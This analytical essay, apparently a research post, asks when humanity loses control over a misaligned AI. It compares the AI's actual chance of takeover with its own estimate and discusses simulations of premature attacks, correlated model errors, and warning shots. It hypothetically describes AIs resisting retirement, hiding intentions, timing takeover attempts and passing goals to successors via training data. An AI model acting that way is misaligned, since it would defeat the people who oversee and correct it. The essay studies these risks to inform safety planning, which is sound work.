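The weak point in the argument is its last step. Depending on an AI's choices is dangerous, but humans may be able to end the dependence before the AI acts, just as a bank can change the combination once it discovers its mistake.

Suppose the underestimating AI tries to take over as soon as it believes it has a 50% chance. If nobody intervenes, it tries on day 70, when its actual chance is 70%. But suppose that on day 55 its developers improve their security and cut the actual chance from 55% to 25%. The chance still rises by a point a day, so it doesn't reach 50% again until day 80. If the AI hasn't noticed the new security, it still tries on day 70, but with only a 40% chance. If it has noticed, it waits until day 100, when its chance is 70%. Day 50, when the actual chance first reached 50%, was therefore not the point of no return, because the developers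 could still make the attempt less likely to succeed or delay it by 30 days, depending on whether the AI noticed the change.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar condition, which it calls a state of vulnerability. AIs in this state have enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them, but something still has to trigger it, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. The paper treats the state as a precondition for losing control. Stix and colleagues want society to hold it in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, limits on what AIs can affect, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but they doubt that society can avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely.

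Carlsmith likewise thinks that the default path to superintelligent agents probably leads to a situation where humans stay in power only through some mixture of restricting what AIs can do and AIs not choosing to seek power. If we called control "lost" whenever that was true, it would be lost for as long as such AIs existed, even if they never harmed anyone, which seems a poor use of the word.

The definitions of control in the literature mostly support this. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that Stix and colleagues quote, refers to AIs that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI that still follows instructions on day 55 isn't outside human control in that sense. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people in the example can still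 run hospitals and grow food, but they can't reliably stop this particular AI if it turns on them. Chin and colleagues also insist that control comes in levels, which seems right here because humans have lost something important by day 55, but not everything.

The choice of 50% also weakens the argument. If the AI tries on day 50, humans have an even chance of defeating it and learning from the attempt. The claim that control is effectively lost would require p to be near 100%, which happens weeks later. A lower threshold gives an earlier date but makes it less convincing that it is too late by then.

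A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that humans have no signal to act. The AI cooperates on day 51 just as it did on day 49. That the developers improve their security on day 55 is an assumption of the example. Real developers might have no particular reason to do it that week, and the takeover attempt could be the first clear sign that they should have.

This reply is strong, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which French commanders expected to slow an invading army for at least three days and probably a week. Germany came through the forest in May 1940, faster than France could respond. France had had years to close the gap, so its weakness there had been reversible. Some war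 games had even given warning that Germany could come that way, but French commanders ignored them.

So a signal can come from something other than the enemy's behaviour. Developers can test what their AIs can do, run their own equivalent of war games, and improve security on a fixed schedule even if nothing looks wrong. These measures could lower p even if nobody knew it had passed 50%. But they may miss the abilities that matter, and France shows that people don't always act on the results.

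The means of correction may also fail. In 1982, NASA sent a software update to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to fix a battery problem. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive any more updates. If humans rely on AIs to monitor other AIs and guard computer networks, a fault in those AIs could disable the tools meant for fixing it. Humans might then be unable to lower p in practice, even if it would be easy in principle.

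For similar reasons, the point of no return could come before the objective threshold. Kokotajlo imagines a highly capable AI still confined to its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to align it, and rival groups that can't be persuaded of the danger in time are about to build their own. He also imagines weaker AIs making so much money that slowing their development becomes politically impossible. In both cases, the people who could have changed course no longer can, even if no AI is able to take over yet, so a date based on p alone would be too late.

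The view still supports a rule for planning, which is that any safeguard that has to work without further warning should be in place before the objective threshold, whatever the AI believes at the time. Nobody can observe that threshold directly, so developers should set the deadline earlier than their best estimate of it. If they expect it on day 50 but could be wrong by 15 days, they should be ready by day 35.

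People disagree about how much can be done before the threshold. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that work with weaker AIs, including safety research and strengthening the world's defences, could substantially change the probability of catastrophe. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about whether such work will carry over past the threshold. Both views make the time before the threshold valuable, but neither implies that the time after it is worthless.

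The rule therefore does not imply that control is already lost. This matters because developers who believed on day 60 that they had lost control would have little reason to fix a newly discovered security hole, but they would fix it right away if they knew only that they might get no warning.

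## The view that nothing is lost until the AI believes it can win

The case for the subjective threshold starts from the fact that a developer can fix a security hole on day 60 of the running example only because the AI hasn't acted yet. An AI decides what to do based on q, its own estimate of its chance, and p, the actual chance, affects that decision only through q. If the AI that underestimates its chance by 20 points spends day 60 writing code as usual, its 60% chance of taking over has so far harmed nobody. Its developers can still retrain it or tighten their security, and governments can still pass laws.

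People might escape the danger without learning about it. For example, the company might retire this AI on day 65 because a cheaper model has come out, and the AI might not resist. Anyone who puts the point of no return on day 50 has to say that humanity lost control and then got it back by accident.

The chance of success an AI requires before it attempts a takeover may be above or below 50%. A more careful version of the view is therefore that nothing is lost until the AI's estimate of its chances reaches the level it requires, and even then the attempt may fail.

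### A company that makes its AI overconfident

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak argues that AI progress is continuous, so people will have more than one chance to get safety right. A commenter asked how there could be a continuous path from an AI that would fail to take over to one that would succeed. The commenter credits Nina Panickssery with one possible answer, that an AI can be more or less likely to succeed. To try to work out what that would mean, the commenter used a model in which the chance of success rises by one percentage point a day.

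In the model, the AI's chance of success rises smoothly, and the AI commits itself fully once its own estimate of that chance reaches a threshold, such as 23%. Everything looks fine through day 22, and on day 23 the AI tries to take over.

The cautious company in the example inflates the AI's estimate by five points, which brings the attempt forward to day 18. It may also add security around the copy it is testing. If it contains the attempt, it can study an AI that it has caught trying to take over. An attractive feature of the subjective threshold is that, if the AI's estimate sets the date of the attempt, people who can influence the estimate can choose a date that suits them.

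The commenter saw many problems with the plan, the first being that nobody knows how high the AI's estimate of its chance of success must be before it strikes. If it waits for an estimate of 99%, the same five-point error means it strikes when its actual chance is 94%. To lower that actual chance to 18%, the company would have to add 81 points to the AI's estimate.

Nobody knows the AI's decision rule either. It might have no threshold for acting and just try harder as its estimate of its chances rises, doing very little on day 1, something on day 10 and a good deal on day 50. The commenter thinks this would be a terrible strategy for the AI, and that humanity might well beat AIs that followed it.

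The company also needs to know the AI's estimate, or it can't tell whether the deception is working. The commenter gives roughly even odds that researchers will learn to read such beliefs from an AI's internal workings. People may not know the AI's actual chance of winning either. The commenter expects a period when experts can't say whether the best AIs could escape or take over, and disagree about the odds.

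Researchers might not learn much even from a contained attempt. They would want to make the AI hold back when its estimate is above 23%, but the commenter doesn't know how they would do this and suspects they might only raise the AI's threshold enough to delay an attempt by a couple of days. Repeating the experiment is also dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 18% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is about 55%.

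A company might instead want to persuade its AI that the AI is weaker than it really is. In the same model, lowering the AI's estimate of its chance of success by five percentage points delays the attempt until day 28, when its actual chance is 28%. This gives the company five more days but makes the eventual attempt more likely to succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar test in their online supplement, which participants quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Researchers could simulate an opportunity to take over, or tamper with the AI's internal states so that it thinks it has one. Yudkowsky and Soares object that researchers could use the results to predict what the AI would do with a real opportunity only if their theory of how it thinks is right, and nobody can fully check that theory in advance. The AI's thinking may also change a lot as it becomes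 more capable. So people might raise q and still learn little about what the AI would do if it reached the same estimate by itself.

### What Barak expects people to see first

Barak replied that the model seems to assume an AI that cares only about escaping and taking over the world. If alignment fails, he expects AIs to develop a tendency to pursue covert goals, and he expects people to be able to observe and track that tendency. He cited a paper he co-wrote that found some of it in existing AIs. If researchers don't fix it, he thinks deployed AIs will cause visible harm well before any of them can take over.

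In terms of q and the bar, an AI decides separately about each small thing it might do behind its developers' backs. It could be incapable of taking over the world and still correctly believe that it can cheat on a test. Barak's example is an AI that already runs a decent-sized company and could use it to pursue its goals. As he reads Yudkowsky and Soares, this AI would keep pretending to be perfectly aligned so that a successor could one day take over the world, which he finds unlikely.

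He also objected to treating the AI as a single entity. Many copies may be running, and several companies may have AIs of similar ability. Even if every copy correctly calculates whether to try to escape, some might get caught, unless detection is infinitely bad for them, in which case they would never try.

The numbers can support Barak's view quite strongly. If 20 copies each try to escape, and each independently has a 5% chance of being caught, there is a 64% chance that people catch at least one. With 100 copies, the chance is over 99%. But copies of one model may all use the same method, so people might catch all of them or none. And if the copies agree that the odds are poor, they won't try to escape, so there will be no attempts for people to detect.

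A co-author of the same paper disagreed with Barak, predicting that by default the rate of observed misbehaviour will fall to zero as models get better at noticing tests and developers do more safety training, and that this will look like progress. The co-author argued that companies have commercial reasons to train against the misbehaviour they notice without fixing its cause. Companies may also tolerate some misbehaviour from a model that is useful enough, and the co-author gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as examples.

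Another commenter described a case in which AIs above some level of ability reliably hide their intentions, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the AIs too weak to hide their intentions, and these may differ in important ways from the more capable ones. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study. He still expected useful results, though one of them might be that the problem gets worse as models grow.

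The case for the subjective threshold also assumes that an AI that isn't attempting a takeover isn't preparing for one. A commenter suggested that an AI able to cause moderate harm would hold off, because people would shut it down, and would instead pass its goals to the next generation of models through the training data it writes for them. It could do this even if it believed it had no chance of taking over. Retiring it on day 65 would then do much less to prevent a takeover, because later models might already have its goals.

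Barak objects that stories of this kind require an AI to hide its intentions perfectly, while "current AI systems are not perfect at anything". This is a good objection to the story of the AI that tampers with training data, because that AI has to do something difficult without getting caught. It is weaker against an AI that waits, which only has to do the work its developers trained it to do.

Barak thinks humanity will have many shots at getting AI safety right and could miss them all. He doesn't claim that people will make good use of the failures they see. This concession is important for the subjective threshold, because the time before an AI acts is valuable only if people use it.

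### Whether an AI can do what it does not know how to do

Some people might go further and deny that the AI could take over on day 50 in any useful sense. Imagine someone in front of a safe that opens with three numbers, each between 0 and 99. She can turn the dial to any number, so she could easily make the movements that would open the door. But she doesn't know which of the million combinations is right. If the owner asks whether she can open the safe, the sensible answer is no.

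Logicians have a precise version of this distinction. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) treats a strategy as a plan that specifies what an agent will do in every possible state. If the agent can't tell two states apart, the plan must specify the same action in both. An agent has "subjective" ability if one such plan succeeds from every state the agent considers possible, because it then knows the plan will work. For "objective" ability, the plan only has to succeed from the actual state. An agent has a weaker kind of ability if it might succeed when allowed "lucky guesses along the way".

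The woman at the safe has the objective ability to open it, since dialling the right combination would work, but she lacks the subjective ability, because no single combination opens every safe she might be facing.

An agent can also know that a winning strategy exists without knowing what it is. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) gives a wartime example in which the British, after receiving an intelligence report, know they can save a convoy but don't know how. An AI could easily be in this position. It might be confident that some series of actions would defeat humanity's defences, since no defences are perfect, but not know which actions those are.

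However, ignorance doesn't always prevent success. Jamroga and colleagues describe a man who wants to force a voter to choose a particular candidate but can't see her ballot. He can punish her unless she brings him proof that she voted for that candidate. This guarantees that she either votes as instructed or is punished, even if he never learns how she voted. An AI might likewise find a plan that works whatever security its developers have installed.

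The logicians' standard is also too demanding for an AI that is willing to gamble. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) discusses a game in which player A wins if both players choose the same value, and player B wins if they don't. B doesn't know A's choice, so B knows that a winning move exists but not which one it is. Yet if the players were choosing from a hundred numbers, B could pick one at random and win 99% of the time. The lack of a guarantee would be unlikely to stop an AI with odds like that.

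Jamroga and colleagues prefer the subjective notion partly because it is more useful for solving games. A card player, for example, wants a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. But the owner of the safe loses just as much to a thief who guesses the combination as to one who knows it.

The argument from knowledge also supports the subjective threshold less than it first appears to, because p already accounts for what the AI knows. If an AI has no workable plan, its attempt would probably fail, so p is low and the AI hasn't reached the objective threshold.

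Lacking a plan is different from lacking confidence in one. Suppose a locksmith could open a safe by feel in an hour but thinks this model is too hard for her. She can still open it in roughly the sense people usually mean, because she would succeed if she tried. She has a capability she doesn't recognise, whereas someone who has never picked a lock doesn't have it at all. The locksmith's hour of work is part of her attempt, so an AI's search for a plan should count as part of its attempt too. An AI's current lack of a plan therefore protects people only if it couldn't find one in time.

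The definitions are even stricter for groups of AIs. In *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023), a group has an ability only if its strategy works from every state that at least one member considers possible. Adding one badly informed copy to a group of a thousand could therefore mean that the group no longer has the ability to take over. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) mentions another version based on common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. These stricter definitions offer little reassurance in practice, because the well-informed copies could tell the others what they know or leave them out of the plan.

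### How quickly an estimate can change

Relying on an AI's low estimate of its chances of taking over is risky mainly because the estimate can change instantly, with no outward sign. One paragraph of text could raise it, whereas the actual chance usually rises because of things that take time and leave traces, such as a training run or access to more computers.

Suppose the underestimating AI reads an accurate assessment of itself on day 60. Within seconds, its estimate of its chance of winning rises from 40% to 60%. Its developers have done nothing to make it stronger and see nothing unusual, but if its threshold for acting is 60%, it is now ready.

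Testing what an AI can do helps developers find out whether it has passed the objective threshold for takeover, but the AI could learn the same thing by reading the results. Developers would need to keep the results from the AI, which is hard if it helps run the tests or can search the internet once developers publish them.

Finding a plan can be just as sudden. *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, a chapter on the logic of action, tries to capture the intuition that an agent that intends to achieve something and knows how to achieve it will do so. If a misaligned AI already wants to take over, a plan may be all it lacks. A really new plan could also raise p, for example if the AI stumbles on a flaw in its monitoring that it would never have found by searching. So p doesn't always rise slowly, although it can't rise just because the AI becomes more optimistic.

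With more copies, the change is likely to come sooner. If ten copies each have an independent 2% chance a day of discovering the error, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will discover it within 20 days, compared with 33% for a single AI. The copy that discovers it could then tell the others.

A commenter under Barak's post suggested a worse possibility, that monitors might miss a short thought in which an AI decides not to think about takeover because it can't win yet. The AI's estimate would then be out of date rather than biased. If it concluded on day 30 that its chance of success was 30%, and didn't reconsider, it would still be cooperating on day 100, when an attempt is certain to succeed. Anything that prompted it to reconsider then would cause an immediate takeover.

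### From day 50 to day 80

If an AI could take over but doesn't realise it, how that situation ends depends on what the AI and its developers do in the meantime. Suppose again that the AI underestimates its chance of success by 20 percentage points and will attempt a takeover only if it believes that chance is at least 60%.

| Day | Actual chance | AI's estimate | What happens if nobody intervenes |
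|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 30% | Unrecognised capability begins |
| 60 | 60% | 40% | An accurate AI with the same bar would try |
| 70 | 70% | 50% | The AI comes to believe that it could prevail, but waits for better odds |
| 80 | 80% | 60% | The AI tries |

The AI fails to recognise its capability for only 20 days, and holds back for another ten until it meets its bar for acting. Because it underestimates itself, humans get 20 more days than they would with an accurate AI, but they then face a stronger attempt.

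The period could end safely if the developers retrained or retired the AI before day 80. Suppose that on day 65, when the AI's actual chance of taking over is 65% and its own estimate is 45%, they announce that they will retire it. Cooperating would then mean accepting retirement, so how confident the AI must be before it attempts a takeover depends on how bad it thinks retirement would be.

On day 65, the AI estimates its chance of winning at 45%, but its actual chance is 65%. Suppose it values success at 100 and failure at nothing. If it values retirement at 20, it fights, because it needs only a 20% chance of winning to prefer fighting, and it will probably win. If it values retirement at 50, perhaps because the developers have credibly promised to preserve it, it accepts retirement. An AI with an accurate estimate would fight in both cases, but even it would accept retirement if it valued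 it at 70. The AI's mistake therefore protects people only if the minimum chance at which it would fight lies between its estimate and its actual chance, here between 45% and 65%. Developers could also retire the AI without warning, so that it never gets to choose, but this works only if the AI doesn't anticipate it.

Better security could also make the period end safely, but only if it lowers the AI's chance of success rather than just stopping it from rising. Suppose that from day 65 the defences improve exactly as fast as the AI does. Its chance stays at 65% and its estimate of that chance stays at 45%, so it doesn't try. But if it read something on day 200 that corrected its estimate, it would attack at once with a 65% chance of success.

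An AI that corrects its error before day 60 tries to take over on day 60, as an accurate AI would. If it corrects the error later, it tries immediately, and its chance of success is higher the longer it has been wrong. If the AI has a 2% chance of discovering its error each day from day 50, there is about an 18% chance that it tries on day 60, a 27% chance that it tries between then and day 80, and a 55% chance that it remains wrong until day 80. On average, its attempt has about a 74% chance of success.

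Whether humans benefit from the delay depends on how likely they are to end the danger safely during it. The accurate AI's attempt on day 60 succeeds 60% of the time. If humans have a constant daily chance of safely ending the danger from day 60 onwards, that chance must be above about 1.4% for the 20 extra days to reduce the overall risk of takeover. A daily chance of 3% lowers the risk from 60% to about 44%, while a daily chance of 0.5% raises it to about 72%.

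If the danger has a 1.4% chance of ending each day, it lasts about 70 days on average. A company that replaced its models that often, at unpredictable times, would just about reach this rate even if it suspected nothing, as long as the old models didn't resist and the new ones were safe.

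## The view that overconfident AIs will try first and fail

An AI that underestimates its chances gives people extra time only if no other misaligned AI tries first. If there are many misaligned AIs, the date of the first attempt depends on the most optimistic one. Some people find this reassuring because they expect a badly overconfident AI to attack long before it is ready and lose, after which the world would take the danger seriously.

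The blogger titotal (2024) makes a detailed case for this view in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*. The title refers to a video from the online game World of Warcraft, in which a team spends a long time planning an attack until a player called Leeroy charges in early and gets them all killed. titotal complains that people who write about AI risk concentrate on a near-flawless AI that could reliably defeat humanity, when a much worse AI might attack first and ruin the better one's plans.

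The argument depends on some AIs being capable enough to attempt a takeover and foolish enough to attempt it too early. Some people are both capable and foolish. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy, and Brian Josephson, who won the Nobel prize in physics, believed in psychokinesis. titotal also imagines uploading the mind of Bob, a bricklayer who drinks, gambles and thinks the Earth is flat. The upload would count as an AGI and would be worth a fortune, since companies could make any number of copies, but it would probably be hopeless at conquering the world.

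Bob shows only that a foolish AGI is possible. A better reason to expect overconfidence is that an AI's chances of taking over are so hard to estimate that even a generally sensible AI could be far off. It would have to predict how people all over the world would react to something unprecedented, and perhaps how well a weapon nobody had ever built would work. It could test some of its assumptions, but the tests might expose it.

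### A thousand guesses

titotal illustrates the argument with a simple simulation. A thousand AIs are secretly plotting against humanity, and each guesses how many years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years. The guesses also average ten years and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of them fall between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks when the time it guessed is up.

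Most of these AIs forecast quite well, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. In the simulation with a thousand AIs, the first attack most often comes at about 3.8 years and never comes close to ten. With ten AIs, the most common date is about 7.5 years, and the first attacker is still almost never ready. With three, titotal finds a decent chance that the first attack is on time and an equal chance that it is at least four years early.

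These results are easy to check. Each guess has a 50% chance of being ten years or more, so the chance that every guess is that high is 12.5% for three AIs and about 0.1% for ten. The chance that the first of three attacks comes at least four years early is about 7%, so the comparison is slightly more favourable to the AIs than it was in the simulation.

The average date of the first attack is

mean − m × standard deviation,

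where m depends only on the number of guesses. Statisticians usually work out m for the highest of n values, but a bell curve is symmetrical, so the lowest is on average just as far below the mean. There is no simple exact formula for every n. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give m ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is very close to the exact values for small groups in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

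| Number of AIs | m | Average date of first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 years |

The average for a thousand AIs is slightly below the most common date of 3.8 years because a few extremely low guesses pull it down.

Each additional AI has less effect than the last. With a million AIs, m is only about 4.9, although that is enough for the first attack to come after about three months. The spread of the guesses matters at least as much as the number of AIs. If the standard deviation were four years instead of two, the first attack by one of ten AIs would come at about 3.8 years, almost as early as with a thousand AIs and the smaller spread.

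### The most optimistic judge

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general pattern. If any member of a group can act alone, and each judges independently whether acting is a good idea, the group will act too often, because it takes only one member who overestimates the benefits. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who in 1859 imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

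In their model, each judge estimates the value of an action with a random error. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The probability p that a single judge wrongly approves the action is about 16%. The chance that at least one of N judges approves it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 50% for four judges and 97% for twenty.

This can happen even if none of the judges is biased. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate, while its highest estimate becomes more exaggerated. So evidence that AIs judge their chances correctly on average wouldn't rule out a premature takeover attempt. Ruling one out would also require knowing how much their estimates vary.

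Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone in the group wants to benefit everyone else. AIs plotting to seize power for themselves are more like bidders at an auction, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. A rational bidder bids less than her estimate, since winning would be a sign that she was too optimistic.

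An AI could reason similarly that if it is about to attack and no other AI has, the others may know something it doesn't. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, only if it is at least 1. The agents can raise their thresholds in this way without communicating.

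Correcting for overconfidence is harder for an AI plotting a takeover than for a bidder in an auction. The AI needs a rough idea of how many others are in its position, and they are all hiding. If it waits, it also may not get another chance, because a rival's attack might succeed or cause a crackdown. Only one AI has to neglect the correction for an early attack to happen.

The same problem affects groups of AIs that plan to strike together. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any member of a group can spoil a joint plan, too many plans will be spoiled. If ten AIs could win only by acting at the same time, each would have to trust the other nine not to move early. titotal argues that even rational AIs would struggle to cooperate, since they couldn't be sure that the others were rational too. A cartel of AIs might try to eliminate reckless ones, but people might notice.

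Among humans, institutions usually keep the curse under control. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should probably pass it on, because later stages of testing are designed to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where society has no safeguards yet, and mentions future AI as one example. He is writing about human decisions, but his point seems to apply even more strongly to hostile AIs, which would have no regulator or treaty to restrain the most reckless of them.

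### When AIs make the same mistake

The thousand AIs in the simulation guess independently, but real AIs might not, since many would be copies of one model, and different developers use similar data and methods. Each AI's error has a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own, and only the second part makes one AI attack before another.

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get the results for correlated values from the independent ones. If every pair of guesses has correlation ρ, the average date of the first attack becomes

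mean − m × standard deviation × √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.9, the square root is about 0.32, and the first of the thousand attacks comes at about 8 years on average instead of 3.5. On this measure, a thousand AIs with such similar guesses are equivalent to about four with independent guesses. The correlation has to be very high to have this much effect; at 0.5, the first attack still comes at about 5.4 years.

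The shared error also shifts all the AIs' guesses together, typically by about 1.9 years earlier or later. If they all overestimate how much preparation they need, even the most optimistic AI may wait until it is ready. With a correlation of 0.9, the first attack has roughly a one in seven chance of coming after year ten, which would practically never happen with a thousand independent guesses.

Correlation also brings the attacks closer together in time. The typical AI attacks about six and a half years after the first one if the AIs' guesses are independent, but only about two years after if the correlation is 0.9. People would get a later warning and have less time to act on it.

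Nobody has measured how similar AIs' estimates of a takeover would be, but there is evidence that AIs make similar mistakes in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, using a leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

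Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which is more worrying for the Leeroy Jenkins argument. If this continues, the AIs most capable of attempting a takeover will also differ least in their guesses.

These percentages can't be converted into a value of ρ. They also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often one model fails where another succeeds. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes those cases. It takes every pair of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. A similar measure would be useful for takeover estimates, because a lone early attack requires one AI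 to overestimate its chances while the others don't.

Copies of a single model would probably make even more similar errors than different models do. Their errors wouldn't be identical, since each copy would see different information in its work, and one might come across a bad argument that takeover is easy. But a company that runs a million copies of one model would get far fewer than a million independent guesses about whether a takeover would succeed.

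### New releases and the speed of progress

The thousand AIs also all start at the same time, whereas real companies release models one after another. titotal therefore ran a second simulation with releases spread over five years. The preparation time an AI actually needs falls from ten years for the earliest models to one year for the latest. The standard deviation of the guesses falls from three years to one, since better models should be better forecasters. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

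Weaker models have a head start in this simulation and are the worst at judging when they are ready. The last model arrives in year five and needs one year to prepare, so a well-prepared attack could come by year six. If an earlier attack failed at 1.7 years, people would have about four years to prepare for the later one.

If progress is faster, an accurate model can attack before an overconfident one. In a longer simulation, titotal spread the releases over 50 years. Over that period, the required preparation fell from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation of the models' guesses fell from ten years to 0.1. An accurate late model attacked first. An early model whose guess was 20 years too low would have attacked in year 80, but the last model, released in year 50, was ready in year 51. When titotal reduced the initial requirement to 70 years, the same early model would attack in year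 50, so the first attack was premature again.

So the AIs do best if they improve quickly and the early ones don't make very large errors. titotal thinks this combination is unlikely, and adds that it would at least give people decades to uncover the plots.

An AI might also improve so quickly that it goes from harmless to unstoppable before any AI has time to make a mistake. titotal concedes that the argument would fail in that case, but considers such a jump extremely unlikely. Even if one were coming, weaker AIs could still attack before it began.

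The simulations measure errors in years. If AIs instead misjudge their chances by a fixed number of percentage points, as in the running example, faster progress leaves less time between a premature attack and one by an accurate AI. Suppose ten AIs make independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The most optimistic will overestimate its chance by about 31 points. If the actual chance rises by five points a day, people have less than a week to learn from its attack before an accurate AI would make one.

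### Whether the first attempt would fail

An overconfident AI can still succeed. How likely this is depends on how high a chance of success it requires before trying. The table shows the actual chance of success at the first attempt, again assuming independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Number of AIs | Largest overestimate, on average | Actual chance if the bar is 60% | Actual chance if the bar is 99% |
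|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 points | 43% | 82% |
| 10 | 31 points | 29% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 65 points | 0% | 34% |

If the ten AIs act once they estimate a 60% chance of success, the first attempt will probably fail. If they all wait until their estimate reaches 99%, the first attempt will still be premature by their own standards, but it will probably succeed. Risk-averse AIs weaken the case for expecting a warning because they wait longer, and the most overconfident of them may by then be strong enough to win anyway.

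titotal accepts this but doubts that every AI would be so cautious. An AI that knew it was too flawed to defeat humanity reliably might still attack on a million-to-one chance if it valued success enough. It might also hurry because a stronger rival was coming. These would be knowing gambles rather than mistakes, but they would fail just as often.

An AI that is bad at forecasting a takeover is probably also bad at carrying one out, which is another reason to expect failure. This seems right on average. However, the same essay describes a hypothetical AGI that is superintelligent at mathematics and hopeless at geopolitics. An AI with uneven abilities could misjudge how governments would respond and still be extremely good at breaking into their computers.

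Even easily defeated attempts become dangerous if there are enough of them, so the argument is strongest if the first failure changes what people do.

The timing of the first attack also depends on how many AIs are hostile. If one in a hundred of the thousand AIs is hostile, there are ten guesses instead of a thousand, and the first attack comes years later. titotal finds this somewhat reassuring, because people should get many warnings if hostility is common and will have plenty of friendly AIs to help defend them if it is rare.

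This reasoning is less comforting if AIs share their flaws. A mistake in one company's training process could make every copy of its model hostile and give them all nearly the same estimate of their chances of taking over. People would then have little reason to expect an early warning from one overconfident AI's failed attempt, and few friendly AIs to rely on.

Some researchers are optimistic that training will produce safe AIs by default. titotal hopes they are right, and thinks people could get warnings even then, from humans who misuse AI or from AIs that make terrible mistakes while trying to help. For example, a military drone might mistake paintball players for soldiers. Such accidents could frighten the public, but they would reveal nothing about AIs that want power.

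### Strong and weak warnings

A failed attempt helps only if people respond to it well, and titotal expects them to. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed air travel for decades, and the Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power even though its death toll was surprisingly low. If an AI deliberately killed people, the demand for strict controls would be enormous, and several such attacks might lead to a total ban.

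AI safety researchers sometimes distinguish strong warning shots from weak ones. In a strong warning shot, an AI tries to take over the world and fails. A weak one involves a smaller harm, such as an AI embezzling money from a company it runs. Weak ones seem more likely, partly because stealing money takes much less power than taking over the world, and partly because an AI that wants to take over has a reason to wait. But weak ones would probably increase caution less.

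The argument from overconfidence matters so much to the debate because it predicts strong warnings. If only weak ones occur, it is much less clear that people will change course. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity's response as "a collective shrug". They admit that the experiments were contrived and that the AIs tried to escape only a small fraction of the time.

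They also expect any AI disaster that people survive to come from a fairly weak AI, so people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that the real danger was bad people, or that a smarter AI would have recognised the request and refused.

Both sides cite the September 11 attacks, and titotal uses them to show how strongly people react to a frightening new threat. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. The two readings are compatible, because a large shock can produce drastic action even though the choice of action depends heavily on what influential people wanted beforehand.

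The COVID-19 pandemic is a less encouraging case. Experts had long warned that research on making viruses more dangerous could cause a pandemic, and nobody could rule out that a laboratory leak had caused this one. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares found that, as of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted around the world and the issue had become more political.

A more systematic analysis, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, lists what an event would need to bring about effective action. People would have to feel its effects, for example, and blame AI for them. They would also have to respond by opposing further AI development instead of investing more in it.

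The piece doesn't assess a failed takeover attempt, but its criteria are easy to apply to one. An attack that killed people would certainly make an impression, but it might not turn the public against AI development, because people could conclude that they needed better AIs to defend themselves. Anthropic made a similar argument after it disrupted a cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI agent running on its own model, Claude. It said the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defence.

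titotal thinks that people might dismiss one laughable attempt, but can't imagine them ignoring a second, stronger attack and then a third. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests instead that a series of attacks could be less effective as a warning than a single one, because people may get used to attacks that grow worse gradually. Its example is drones, which have gone from dropping tear gas to hunting soldiers without any single moment that shocked the world.

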